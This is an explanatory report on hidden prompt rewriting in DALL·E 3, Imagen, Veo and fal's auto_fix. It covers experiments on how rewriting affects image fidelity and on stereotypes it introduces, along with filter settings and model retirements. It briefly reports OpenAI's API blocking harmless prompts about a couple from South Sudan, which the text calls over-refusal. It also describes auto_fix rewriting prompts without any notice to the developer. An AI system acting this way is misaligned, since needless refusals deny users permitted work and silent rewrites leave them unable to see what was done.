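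Microsoft also let customers weaken the filters. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, every customer could adjust how severe sexual, hateful, violent or self-harm content had to be before DALL·E 3's filters blocked it. Customers with special approval could turn the filters off. Approval was hard to get, and these controls didn't cover the rules on public figures or studio characters. Still, it is difficult to see why a customer trusted to turn off the violence filter couldn't also turn off prompt rewriting, which added harmless details such as a sunset behind Seattle.

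However, a filter may not catch everything. In the election study by Greene and colleagues, OpenAI blocked only a minority of the prompts that named politicians, and the rewriter removed the names from nearly all the rest. If OpenAI had offered an off switch and changed nothing else, its filters would have had to handle those names, and they might have done so successfully. Azure's filters ran on the prompt after rewriting, and if OpenAI's did the same, they rarely received a prompt with a politician's name in it. Neither company published a test of the filters alone.

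This gap in the evidence is a reason for caution about a bare off switch, but it doesn't rule out the developers' proposal to return an error instead of a rewrite. The rewriter has to recognise a politician's name before replacing it, so OpenAI could have used the same judgement to stop the request and report the reason. Microsoft's filters already did something similar, returning errors that indicated which category of content had caused the block. This would have led to more refusals, including some unnecessary ones where a generic substitute would have done no harm. Developers who preferred the substitute could have left rewriting on.

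OpenAI's workaround also weakens the safety argument. The company published a sentence that, when added to a prompt, sometimes got the prompt through word for word. Either the rewriter still made safety edits to these prompts, which means it could separate safety edits from added detail, or OpenAI was content to rely on its other safeguards. It's unclear from the developer guide which was true. In both cases, OpenAI could have offered a proper setting to control the added detail without giving up any protection it was then providing.

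### Retirement

Microsoft and OpenAI both retired DALL·E 3 without giving developers a way to turn off prompt rewriting. Microsoft had planned to retire it on Azure on 18 February 2026, according to a staff reply to Nico (2026), in *Confirmation on DALL·E 3 retirement timeline and extension policy (Azure OpenAI)*, but the final date was 4 March, after which existing deployments stopped working. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company notified customers on 14 November 2025 and removed the model from its API on 12 May 2026.

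Both companies directed developers to OpenAI's GPT Image models, which handle forbidden requests mainly by blocking them. Not every developer could switch at first. Eight days after Azure shut down DALL·E 3, HerrB92 (2026) complained in *Azure OpenAI/Foundry* that the replacements required registration, and expected Microsoft to accept only customers with an enterprise agreement.

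## Experiments on what hidden rewriting does to users' images

Developers' complaints showed how DALL·E 3's rewriting could spoil a picture, but not how often it did or whether people who never complained benefited from it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) came much closer to an answer with a randomised experiment, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They mainly studied how people change their prompts when a better model arrives, and treated rewriting as a secondary comparison.

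### The copying task

Between 12 and 19 December 2023, Jahani and colleagues recruited 2,059 fluent English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a paid research platform. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. Each participant saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to reproduce it by writing prompts, with a minimum of 10 attempts. The targets came from free image libraries and covered marketing, graphic design and architectural photography. Everyone who finished earned $4, and those whose best image ranked in the top fifth for closeness to the target earned another $8.

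The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of three systems, without saying which:

- DALL·E 2, an older model that took prompts as written
- DALL·E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting every prompt, as the API did by default
- DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction in front of each prompt, telling GPT-4 to leave it unchanged

The screen looked like ChatGPT, with the target on one side and the participant's earlier prompts and images on the other. It never showed a rewritten prompt, and participants didn't know that rewriting might happen. The model had no memory of earlier attempts, which participants knew, so they had to send a complete new prompt to fix one detail.

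Jahani and colleagues excluded anyone who sent fewer than 10 prompts, sent the same prompt five times in a row, or skipped the final survey. That left 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

To score the images, they used CLIP, a neural network that turns a picture into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures that look alike or show similar things get similar lists. If *a* is the embedding of the target and *b* that of the attempt, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

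similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. Because the same prompt can produce a different image each time, the researchers generated 10 images from every prompt and averaged the scores. They also repeated the analysis with DreamSim, a measure that agrees better with human judgements of similarity, and the findings held.

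### How much the rewriting cost

| System | Participants | Average similarity, compared with DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 655 | – |
| DALL·E 3, rewriting suppressed | 629 | +0.0164 (95% confidence interval 0.0104 to 0.0224) |
| DALL·E 3, rewriting on | 609 | +0.0069 (p = 0.042) |

People using the newer model made better copies in both groups, but rewriting removed 58% of the advantage (95% confidence interval, 40% to 76%).

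The 58% figure can exaggerate how different the pictures looked. DALL·E 3's full advantage was only about 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores varied), and the part lost to rewriting was roughly 0.11 standard deviations. The percentage is also a ratio of two small differences, one of them barely statistically significant, so the direction of the result is more certain than the exact figure.

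The experiment probably understates what a real off switch would have done, because it compared heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting. OpenAI didn't offer an off switch, so Jahani and colleagues adapted the sentence that OpenAI's developer guide suggested for discouraging rewrites. GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts. The forum threads didn't include a failure rate, and this one is high for anybody who needs exact wording. The changes were milder with the instruction, though. On a scale of textual similarity where 100 is an exact match, the original and final prompts averaged 77 with the instruction and 44 without it.

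Some services now allow a cleaner comparison. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) describes tests of Alibaba's image and video models through an API with a setting, `prompt_extend`, that turns rewriting on or off. Each test item used the same prompt and random seed with rewriting on and off, so the rewriter was the only difference. This comparison wasn't possible for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 or Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, because both always run their language model.

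### Why the copies got worse

Jahani and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-4 was embellishing descriptions while participants were trying to match a particular picture. When they read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 often added details or changed phrasing in ways that didn't help with the copying task. For example, a participant might accurately describe a target image of a white cup on a bare table. If the rewriter added a saucer and morning light, the result would match the target less closely, even if it looked more attractive.

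This is plausible, and it fits one developer's complaint about a sunflower with too many clouds. But the evidence is a qualitative reading of prompts. The researchers didn't report a count of harmful additions or test whether the prompts with the most additions gave the worst copies.

The researchers have stronger evidence that the participants' own wording mattered. Running prompts written for DALL·E 2 on DALL·E 3 produced 51% of the total improvement. Nearly all the rest came from the prompts that DALL·E 3's users had written, which were 24% longer on average. Those prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL·E 2. Participants had learned within 25 minutes, without training, to give the newer model the extra detail it could use. A rewriter that also adds detail does so without seeing the target image, which the participants could see.

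Rewriting could also have done harm by making it harder for participants to learn how to prompt. A participant who changes "blue" to "navy" and gets a different building can't tell whether the new word caused the change or GPT-4 described the building differently this time. Jahani and colleagues similarly note that hidden rewriting may limit people's ability to discover what works.

Their results don't show whether the added details alone damaged the images or whether people also learned less and wrote worse prompts. One test would be to rerun the prompts from the group whose rewriting was suppressed, this time with rewriting on. If those images lost just as much similarity, the added details would be enough to explain the damage. If they lost less, some of the damage probably came from worse prompts. The distinction matters to developers because showing people the rewritten text might help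 them learn, but it wouldn't remove unwanted details such as a saucer.

### When there is no picture to copy

A copying task favours a system that follows prompts exactly, but many people who use image generators have no exact picture in mind and may welcome details they didn't ask for. Jahani and colleagues tested this in a second experiment on 30 June and 1 July 2025, with 2,067 new recruits and the same three systems. Participants designed a logo from a short brief. One brief was for a family-owned brewery in Vermont, whose logo had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. The analysis covered 1,857 people.

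With no target to measure against, a language model compared pairs of logos and picked the one that better met the brief, nearly 21 million times in all. The researchers converted the wins and losses into a strength score for each logo using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that logo *i* beats logo *j* depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of *j* − score of *i*))

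With rewriting suppressed, DALL·E 3 logos scored 0.81 higher on average than DALL·E 2 logos, which means they would beat them about 69% of the time. With rewriting on, the gap was 0.83, or about 70%. Rewriting raised DALL·E 3's advantage by an estimated 3.2%, with a confidence interval from a 5.6% decrease to a 12.1% increase. Jahani and colleagues describe this as a modest improvement, but because the interval includes zero, it is safer to say that they found no clear effect.

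The small gain is uncertain for two reasons. The group with rewriting happened to contain a smaller share of people who had never used GPT (7%, against 11% in the group with rewriting suppressed). The judge was also a language model, which might share GPT-4's bias toward elaborate scenes. Human judges weren't an easy alternative, because when the researchers had people rate about 19,000 pairs, the raters hardly agreed with one another on several briefs.

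Other evidence also suggests that people without a target image prefer the results of rewriting. *VisualPrompter* (2025), a paper on a system that revises prompts after checking the resulting image, reports a test in which 10 annotators each compared 50 pairs of images made from original and revised prompts. They generally preferred the images from revised prompts, both for looks and for how well the content matched. But they were judging other people's requests, so they couldn't know if a revised prompt had lost something the writer cared about.

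These results support letting developers choose whether prompts are rewritten more than they support having rewriting always on or always off. Rewriting hindered people who knew what they wanted but did no measurable harm to people with a loose brief. The provider can't reliably tell from a short prompt which kind of user wrote it, but the developer often can, because an app for matching a shop's existing artwork has different users from an app for brainstorming.

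These experiments don't measure how much safety rewrites worsen users' images. The targets were stock images and the logos were for made-up organisations, so GPT-4 would rarely have had a famous name or brand to remove. The researchers also excluded some prompts for triggering safety filters.

### "Traditional" people in rewritten prompts

Similarity scores can show that rewriting changed the pictures, but not what it added to them. Outsiders needed the rewritten text to see that, and OpenAI's API returned it in the `revised_prompt` field. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) used this text to look for stereotypes.

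Alsudais asked DALL·E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview for pictures of people from 206 countries and territories doing five everyday activities, such as cooking at home or playing soccer in a park. This produced 2,060 images, one for each combination of model, place and activity. The original plan covered 209 places, but OpenAI's API raised safety flags on prompts that mentioned South Sudan. Blocking a picture of a couple from South Sudan cooking dinner is clearly over-refusal. Sudan and Myanmar later had to be dropped too.

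Alsudais then labelled each image by hand, recording whether anyone wore traditional clothing and, for jogging and soccer, whether anyone taking part wore something impractical, such as a suit or a robe. DALL·E 3 put people in traditional clothing in 31% of its pictures. Across both models, the figure was 70% for pictures of people from the Middle East and North Africa.

None of the original prompts contained the word "traditional". GPT-4 added it often, though much more for some activities than for others:

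| Activity | Rewritten prompts containing "traditional" |
|---|---|
| Cooking a meal at home | 88.46% |
| Drinking coffee at a coffee shop | 31.5% |
| Jogging | 10.10% |
| Playing soccer | 4.33% |
| Working from home on a laptop | 0.97% |

When Alsudais asked for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home, GPT-4 rewrote the prompt to describe them "wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire" and preparing a traditional Saudi dish in a kitchen with geometric patterns. It rewrote one sports prompt to have the players dressed suitably for the game "while also reflecting their cultural context", and the resulting image was labeled both traditional and impractical.

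The word was more common in the rewritten prompts that produced stereotyped images. It appeared in 50.3% of rewrites that led to traditional clothing and 16.6% of the others. For the two sports, it appeared in 23.2% of rewrites that led to images Alsudais judged impractical and 4.7% of the others.

The association doesn't prove that the rewriter put the joggers in robes, because the country's name could have caused both the word "traditional" and the robes. If a prompt mentions Yemen, GPT-4 may be more likely to write "traditional", and the image model may be more likely to draw a robe even without that word. In a cooking prompt, "traditional" may also describe the food rather than the clothing. Nearly nine in ten cooking prompts contained the word, and cooking scenes were also among the most likely to show traditional clothing, so some of the gap between 50.3% and 16.6% may reflect the difference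 between cooking and the other activities.

The sports figures avoid the stew problem but have another limit. The word appeared in 23.2% of the rewrites behind DALL·E 3's 56 impractical images, or roughly 13, so most of the rewrites didn't contain it. GPT-4 may have suggested the clothing in other terms in some of those. Otherwise, the image model must have added it without being prompted to.

A direct test would have been to delete "traditional" from the rewritten prompts and generate the pictures again with nothing else changed. That was hard with DALL·E 3 because the API would have rewritten the edited prompts too. Alsudais also collected the cooking and soccer rewrites in early 2025 and the others late that year, so a change to the rewriter in between could explain some of the differences between activities.

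Gemini's pictures had a similar pattern, with traditional clothing in 26% of them and impractical clothing in 18% of the sports scenes, compared with 14% for DALL·E 3. Google's API, unlike OpenAI's, returned no rewritten prompts, so Alsudais could not tell whether Gemini's language model had also added "traditional" to the prompts or the image generator had produced the clothing without it. A developer who received complaints about the pictures would have the same problem. With DALL·E 3, the developer could at least search the logs for the word and try naming the clothes in the prompt.

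Automatic quality checks might not have caught the problem. Alsudais had CLIP and two other models score how well each picture matched its original prompt, and on average all three gave higher scores to the pictures with traditional clothing. For DALL·E 3's images, GPT-4.1 mini's average was 75.7 with traditional clothing and 67.6 without. When Alsudais removed the country from the text used for scoring, the gap disappeared or reversed for two of the three models. A provider that tuned its rewriter to raise such scores could reward the stereotype.

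### Letting people see or edit the rewrite

Nobody in Jahani and colleagues' experiment saw the rewritten prompt, so the experiment can't show whether seeing it would have helped. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same rewriter, then hiding the rewritten prompt from some, showing it to others, and letting the rest edit it. The later studies described here test related questions instead.

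The largest experiment is in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026), which uses a system that asks users what they want before it adds anything to their prompts. For example, someone who types "an app icon for hiking" sees pictures of mountains, boots, backpacks and trails, and picks one. The system adds the choice to an on-screen list of requirements, which the user can correct or extend at any time. It chooses each question to reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants. When the user clicks "Submit", it turns the list into a full prompt.

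In a study by Wen and colleagues, 128 participants worked on creative tasks of their own. They rated the images made with the system 19.8% closer to what they had intended than those made from prompts they wrote by hand, and they didn't report a higher workload. This is encouraging for editable rewriting because participants judged the images against their own intentions, which neither the copying task nor the logo judge could offer. However, the study compared the whole system with manual prompting, so most of the improvement may have come from the system's questions and very little from the visible list. The study also had no group with a hidden rewriter, so it doesn't show how much better an editable list is than what DALL·E 3's users had.

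*GenTune* (2025) comes closer to testing how much being able to read the prompt helps by itself. It describes a tool for professional designers that links parts of a long prompt to parts of the picture. In the experiment, designers used both this tool and a simpler one. Both displayed the full prompt, so the comparison tests what the links add when designers can already read the text. That is a sensible thing to test, because a rewritten prompt can run to a long paragraph, and a designer who dislikes one lamp in the picture has to find the words that produced it.

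A readable paragraph also doesn't show what changed, which was a weakness of `revised_prompt`. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) presents a rewriter that deletes, moves and inserts words, with a prototype screen where a user can inspect each edit and mark objects that the rewriter must preserve. In one example, the prompt describes a person with an umbrella waiting by a building. The record of edits shows the rewriter rearranging the sentence, then adding "intricate, elegant, highly detailed" and the names of three artists. A developer with a rule against imitating artists could spot those names immediately. However, the finished prompts can be clumsy. In this one, the person becomes "a waiting by the building person".

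Some evidence about how people use this sort of control comes from image editing, where the AI proposes changes to a picture instead of a prompt. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) tested AI suggestions that participants could adjust with sliders or undo. One participant didn't feel pushed by the suggestions because "I could just remove them again". Another liked adjusting the numbers directly instead of prompting the AI repeatedly. Participants could hand over part of the work without feeling that they had lost control, provided they could inspect, adjust or reject what the AI did. Some also wanted to decide whether the AI stepped in at all.

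## Google's enhancePrompt setting in Imagen and Veo

Google let developers turn off prompt rewriting, an option DALL·E 3's critics had asked OpenAI for. In Imagen, its family of image models, and Veo 2, a video model, developers could do this by setting the enhancePrompt parameter to false. The main weakness was that developers could see little of the rewriting while it was on. By late 2026, Google had scheduled the retirement of every model with a clearly documented off switch.

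### The request and the response

Google sold Imagen through two APIs, the Gemini Developer API and one on Google Cloud, in a service then called Vertex AI. Google Cloud lists prompt rewriting as on by default for the three Imagen 4 models (standard, fast and ultra) and for one version of Imagen 3, `imagen-3.0-generate-002`. According to *Generate images*, a copy of Google's API reference from the Imagen 3 period, the other Imagen models of the time didn't support the `enhancePrompt` setting.

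A request for two pictures with rewriting off looked like this (the prompt is invented):

```json
{
  "instances": [
    { "prompt": "A birthday cake on a picnic table" }
  ],
  "parameters": {
    "sampleCount": 2,
    "enhancePrompt": false
  }
}
```

If the developer left out the enhancePrompt line, rewriting stayed on. Each picture in the response then came with its own `prompt` field, which held the rewritten text:

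```json
{
  "predictions": [
    {
      "mimeType": "image/png",
      "prompt": "(rewrite used for picture 1)",
      "bytesBase64Encoded": "(picture 1)"
    },
    {
      "mimeType": "image/png",
      "prompt": "(rewrite used for picture 2)",
      "bytesBase64Encoded": "(picture 2)"
    }
  ]
}
```

Google Cloud warned that turning rewriting off could reduce both the quality of the images and how closely they matched the prompt. It gave no figures, so developers had to try both settings to judge the loss.

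People who used Google Cloud's website instead of the API had more control. A "Help me write" button opened a window that showed the current prompt and an enhanced version, which the user could edit before generating anything. One of DALL·E 3's critics had proposed a similar feature for developers, but according to its documentation, Imagen's API returned the rewritten prompt together with the finished image.

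### What the rewriter added

Google Cloud's worked example uses an 18-word prompt for an oil painting of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, in the style of Vincent van Gogh. The request is for two pictures, and the API returns two different rewrites, of 129 and 141 words.

| | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | Tuxedo, white shirt, bow tie | Black jacket, white shirt, black bow tie |
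| Top hat | Sitting at a jaunty angle | Black |
| Brushwork | Thick and swirling | Thick impasto strokes |
| Background | Blue, yellow and green | The same colours, in a slightly chaotic swirl |
| Light | A dramatic shadow on the surface below | Sharp shadows that bring out the fabric and fur |
| Mentions of van Gogh | 3 | 3 |

Both rewrites keep everything in the request and mention van Gogh more often than it did. But this is a weak test of whether the rewriter removes artists' names, because van Gogh died in 1890 and even the 100-year rule in ChatGPT's instructions would have allowed his name. A request for Takashi Murakami's style would have been a better test.

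Because each picture had its own rewrite, a request for four pictures could produce four interpretations of the same idea.

A developer's February test, *Googleの画像生成AI「Imagen3」のプロンプト強化の効果とは?* (2025), shows the rewriter working on much plainer prompts. When the prompt described a dog and a cat dancing in snowy Tokyo, the rewriter made them a Shiba Inu and a white Persian cat in the Shibuya district. When the prompt was only five keywords for the same scene, it set the scene in the Shinjuku Gyoen garden and specified a Canon EOS R5 camera. The developer preferred the pictures made with rewriting on, and liked no longer needing a separate language model to expand prompts.

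Both Tokyo rewrites also added traditional architecture, which neither prompt mentioned. Alsudais found the same kind of addition in GPT-4's rewrites of prompts about people from different countries. The camera is more surprising, because Google's rewriter introduced a brand, while OpenAI's was supposed to replace brands with generic descriptions. Two prompts are too few to establish a pattern, but these rewrites seem aimed much more at quality than at safety.

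### Why a fixed seed didn't work

*Generate images* warns that a seed has no effect when enhancePrompt is true, because the rewriter produces a new prompt, which results in a different picture.

Developers who wanted repeatable pictures also had to turn off the watermark, because a seed works only with `addWatermark` set to false, according to Google's *Generate images using text prompts with Imagen on Vertex AI*. The watermark, SynthID, is an invisible signal that can help identify an image as AI-generated. Rewriting and the watermark were both on by default, so a picture-book developer had to turn off both to get the same picture twice, and lost a safeguard unrelated to rewriting.

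Turning enhancePrompt off should have let developers reuse the same detailed rewrite on every run. They could let Imagen rewrite a prompt once, copy the text from the `prompt` field, and send it back with enhancePrompt set to false and a fixed seed. Google doesn't suggest this in its documentation, but Imagen 3 accepted prompts of up to 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), so rewrites as long as the raccoon ones should have fitted. DALL·E 3's API offered no reliable way to reuse a rewrite unchanged.

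### The 30-word limit

The workaround required reading the rewritten prompt, but Google Cloud states that the API returns it only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. It's unclear what happened to longer prompts.

Perhaps the rewriter left long prompts unchanged, so the API had no rewritten prompt to return. That would be sensible, since a long prompt usually contains plenty of detail already. The developer who tried the Tokyo prompts understood the rule this way, but both prompts were short.

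The other possibility is that Google rewrote long prompts too, without showing developers the result. The documentation fits this reading slightly better, because it applies the limit to delivering the rewritten prompt, not to rewriting. Its warning about seeds also doesn't exempt long prompts. Neither point is conclusive, because the documentation may be imprecise.

A developer could have tested whether Imagen rewrote a 40-word prompt by sending it with enhancePrompt on and off, using the same seed and no watermark. Identical pictures would have shown that Imagen hadn't changed the prompt, but different ones wouldn't have proved that it had, because the API might have ignored the seed whenever enhancePrompt was true.

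Developers could easily reach the limit by accident. The request for Serena Williams having coffee with a friend has only 13 words, but the card app places it inside a template before sending it to the API. If the template adds 17 words about paper texture and borders, the prompt reaches 30 words and the developer no longer gets the rewritten text. OpenAI documented no such limit for `revised_prompt`. With long prompts, developers could be sure of the final wording only by turning rewriting off.

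Developers using the Gemini Developer API may not have been able to see the rewritten prompt. A Mintlify-hosted reference for Google's Python library lists it as available only on Vertex AI.

### Whether it also removed names or unsafe details

Google presents enhancePrompt as a quality tool. Its API reference describes the aim as better pictures that reflect the intent of the original prompt, and a more technical reference describes the setting only as a choice to use "the new prompt rewriting logic". Google Cloud's list of parameters that affect safety filtering doesn't include enhancePrompt.

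None of these documents mentions removing names, brands or unsafe content, and no one seems to have published a test of whether the rewriter did so. Microsoft, by contrast, publicly listed copyrighted characters and public figures among the targets of its DALL·E 3 rewriting.

The available evidence supports describing enhancePrompt only as a quality rewrite, but it doesn't prove that Imagen's rewriter made no safety edits. A language model can soften a request without an explicit instruction to do so, and Google's Gemini chatbot made hidden additions to image prompts in 2024.

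A good test would have used short prompts asking for cartoons of named living people, perhaps starting with Serena Williams in Murakami's style. Google's celebrity filter targets photorealistic pictures, so at least some of these prompts should have got past it, and the `prompt` field would have shown whether the names remained after rewriting.

### The separate safety controls

Imagen's documented safety measures were content filters. Developers could adjust them and choose how much the API reported:

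| Setting | What the developer could choose | Default for Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|
| `safetySetting` | How readily the filters block sensitive content, at three levels | The middle level |
| `personGeneration` | People of all ages, adults only, or no people | All ages |
| `includeRaiReason` | Whether the API reports why it blocked something | On |
| `includeSafetyAttributes` | Whether the API returns scores for categories such as violence and hate | Off |

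The Imagen 3 reference also lists a fourth filter level, which blocked very little and which Google restricted to certain customers.

When a filter blocked a prompt, the API returned an error advising the developer to rephrase it. When a filter blocked a picture, the result depended on the `includeRaiReason` setting. In Google Cloud's example, a developer requests four pictures and the filters block two. With the setting off, the API returns the other two without explanation. With it on, the response also includes a reason, either a numerical code or a message giving the number of blocked pictures. Google doesn't charge the customer for the two blocked pictures.

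The codes are fairly specific. Code 29310472 means that the filter found a celebrity in the prompt, while 15236754 means it found one in the picture. Other codes cover personal information, children and third-party content. If the card app received a celebrity code, it could suggest a different subject. Some codes are much less helpful, such as the one in Google's sample error, which belongs to a category called "Other".

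Google was less clear about whether Imagen could draw celebrities. In the Imagen 3 reference, the adults-only setting excludes celebrities, and no other setting allows them. In the later Google guide, the same setting permits adults "including celebrities", although the filter codes still include one for photorealistic celebrities. A developer would have had to send test requests to find out which rule applied.

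Google's documentation suggests that the filters kept running with enhancePrompt set to false, though it doesn't state this outright. Google describes the filters as checking the text prompts and pictures that pass through Imagen, with no exception for prompts that skip the rewriter. Its sample code for Veo 2 also turns off rewriting and disallows generating people in a single request, which would make little sense if the two settings conflicted.

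In principle, developers could give up the rewriter's added detail and keep the filters. But Google, like OpenAI and Microsoft, didn't publish a test of how well the filters worked without the rewriter.

### Veo 2 and Veo 3

Google's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes nearly the same setting for video. Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, could add descriptions, camera movements, transcription and sound effects to a prompt. Rewriting was on by default, and Google gave the same warning about turning it off. The API returned the rewritten prompt only if the original was under 30 words. The instructions list one model, `veo-2.0-generate-001`.

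Runware, which hosts other companies' models, tells customers in its guide *Google* that they can turn off prompt rewriting in Veo 2 but that it is always on in Veo 3.

Google's documents are consistent with this but don't confirm it. Google listed prompt rewriting as a feature of the Veo 3 preview and linked to the instructions for turning it off, which mention only Veo 2. But they describe a rewriter that adds sound effects, and Veo 2 makes silent videos, so Google probably wrote them with Veo 3 in mind.

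Other companies' documentation suggests the opposite. Vercel, another hosting company, lists enhancePrompt as an optional true-or-false setting for both Veo 3.0 and Veo 3.1. One version of Veo 3 on the hosting service Replicate also had the setting. These listings show that a developer could send the value false, but not that Google's model applied it. Runware's explicit statement is better evidence for Veo 3.0, but Veo 3.1's behavior remains uncertain.

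Hidden rewriting of a video prompt could also make a blocked request harder to fix. In the forum post *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share*, a developer describes an ordinary prompt that failed three times in a row. Each time, the API reported that the job had finished without an error, but it returned a vague message about an audio problem instead of a video. If Veo 3.1 adds sounds when it rewrites prompts, it may have added the one that the filter rejected. The post contains no evidence that this happened, but developers can't rule it out without seeing the final prompt.

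### What was left by late 2026

In June 2026, Google announced in its release notes that it would shut down Veo 2 and Veo 3.0 on 30 June and Imagen 4 on 17 August. It had already removed `imagen-3.0-generate-002` from the Gemini Developer API in November 2025, according to its *Gemini deprecations*.

Google describes its shutdown dates as the earliest possible ones, so Imagen's shutdown could have been delayed. However, *從 Imagen 遷移至 Gemini Nano Banana 模型*, a Chinese edition of Google's migration guide, recommends a model released in October and still gives 17 August as the shutdown date for every Imagen model, so Imagen has almost certainly been shut down.

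For video, Google directed Veo 2 users to Veo 3.1, for which Google Cloud had announced no retirement date. Google has since released a newer family of video models, Gemini Omni Flash. The November 2026 announcement of version 1.2, reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, covers longer videos and lower prices but doesn't mention a prompt-rewriting setting.

Google's replacements for Imagen are its Gemini image models, which it calls Nano Banana. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* has a table of Imagen settings and their replacements:

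| What an Imagen developer could do | With a Gemini image model |
|---|---|
| Turn the watermark off | Not supported; every picture has one |
| Disable pictures of people | Not supported; people are allowed by default |
| Request several pictures at once | Not supported; the developer has to repeat the request |
| Choose the shape of the picture | Still supported |

The table lists no replacement for enhancePrompt. The sample requests in Google's *Nano Banana image generation* also contain no rewriting setting, and the sample code reads only text and images from the responses. This matches researchers' experience with these models. Alsudais got no rewritten prompts back from Gemini, and *Pixel is All You Need* couldn't compare results with and without rewriting because the language model always ran.

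The question of developer control over prompt rewriting may not apply to Gemini models in quite the same way. Imagen's rewriter was a separate step that Google could skip, but a Gemini model both interprets the request and generates the image, so there may be no complete rewritten prompt to show.

Developers can adjust how much the model reasons before it generates an image. Google recommends the "minimal" level to replace Imagen 4's fast model and "high" to replace the standard one. Even "minimal" doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the prompt word for word. Some responses also include intermediate pictures from the reasoning stage. CometAPI, which resells access to these models, tells developers to skip these pictures when saving the final image. They might show that the model changed the composition, but not which words of the prompt it disregarded.

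Runware also lets developers give the Gemini image models a standing instruction of up to 50,000 characters. A developer could use it to ask the model to read every prompt literally, much as DALL·E 3's users asked GPT-4 not to change their prompts. Such a request is less dependable than a setting like enhancePrompt.

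## Other services: rewriting as an option, including repair of rejected prompts

Developers can also use Google's Veo video models through hosting companies such as fal, which has a setting called `auto_fix`. If a prompt fails a content-policy check "or other validation checks", which fal doesn't define, the service tries to rewrite the prompt so that it passes. The setting is on by default for text-to-video generation with Veo 3.1.

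Critics of DALL·E 3 had asked OpenAI for a very similar setting, one that rewrites a prompt only if it is unsafe. DALL·E 3's API rewrote every prompt, but `auto_fix` should leave acceptable prompts alone, so an app that only makes videos of birthday cakes might never trigger it.

### When a prompt fails the check

fal's *Veo3 Developer Guide* (2025) describes `auto_fix` as an alternative to rejecting the request, and lists violence, explicit content, celebrity names and minors as triggers. Suppose the greeting-card app starts making short videos, and an end user asks for Serena Williams having coffee with a friend. The prompt would probably fail the check, and the obvious repair is to take out her name.

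The app would then receive an ordinary success response. In fal's documentation, this response contains only a link to the video, without the repaired prompt or any notice of the repair. Developers can also request progress logs, but fal doesn't say whether repairs appear in them. As documented, neither the developer nor the end user is told about a rewrite made by `auto_fix`. DALL·E 3's rewriting was compulsory, but developers could read the rewritten prompt.

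An unwanted repair also costs much more for a video than for an image. By the guide's prices, eight seconds of Veo 3 video with sound cost $3.20, while DALL·E 3's cheapest images cost $0.04 each.

With `auto_fix` off, a prompt that fails the check should produce an error. fal's *Model Errors* gives this error the type `content_policy_violation` and marks it as not retryable. The error can include the rejected prompt, but it doesn't identify the offending words, and the flag may have come from fal's filter or a partner's. The developer guide shows an error that names violence as the cause, but the formal reference shows only a general message about flagged material. Google's own support codes for Veo distinguish celebrities from dangerous content, so a developer who uses Veo through fal may lose that detail.

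fal doesn't publish an example of a repaired prompt or a success rate. fal's *Veo3 prompt guide* describes the aim as preserving creative intent while complying with the policy. That may work for a battle scene with one gory phrase in it. It can't work for the Serena Williams request if the policy forbids the only thing the end user cared about.

### What separate settings allow

fal's *Veo 2* reference lists `auto_fix` beside a second setting, `enhance_prompt`, which controls quality rewriting. Both are on by default. Going by their descriptions, the four combinations should work like this:

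| `enhance_prompt` | `auto_fix` | A prompt that passes the check | A prompt that fails the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Gains detail | Rewritten to comply, if possible |
| On | Off | Gains detail | Rejected with an error |
| Off | On | Used as written | Rewritten to comply, if possible |
| Off | Off | Used as written | Rejected with an error |

The second combination suits the card app. Its end users type short prompts that benefit from extra detail, and when a user asks for something forbidden, the app gets an error it can handle. Developers using DALL·E 3 couldn't choose this combination, because a single compulsory step both added detail and dealt with forbidden requests.

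The third combination can mislead a researcher comparing prompts, because `auto_fix` still rewrites only the prompts that fail the check, and the results don't identify them. fal recommends disabling `enhance_prompt` for precise control over how the model interprets a prompt, so a researcher who follows that advice might assume that Veo receives every prompt word for word.

The documentation also leaves unclear whether the check runs before or after the quality rewrite. If it runs after, a detail added by the rewrite could cause a rejection, as may have happened to the Azure customer who asked for Athena and Alexander the Great. A developer who gets a puzzling error can test for this by turning `enhance_prompt` off and resending the prompt.

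fal's documents disagree about whether `enhance_prompt` works with Veo 3. The developer guide passes it to the model in its sample code, but fal's *Veo 3* reference doesn't list the setting, and neither does the Veo 3.1 reference. Both references list `auto_fix`, along with `safety_tolerance`, which adjusts how strict the moderation is on a scale from 1 to 6. So on Veo 3.1 a developer can still refuse safety repairs, but has no documented way through fal to turn off any quality rewriting that Google's model applies.

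Infron AI's *Veo3* lists both settings, again on by default. Its descriptions match fal's almost word for word, so Infron may be passing requests on to fal, which makes the listing weak evidence that hosts arrived at the design independently. One version of Veo 3 on Replicate had `enhance_prompt` but no `auto_fix`, which suggests that the host, not Google, adds the repair step.

### Whether repair should be the default

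Automatic repair is useful when the filter is wrong. *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share* describes a developer's failed attempts to generate a nonviolent animated documentary scene set in the 1940s. Google didn't charge for the failed attempts, but they used up part of a small daily quota. If a light rewording could have got the scene past the filter, most people in that position would have welcomed it.

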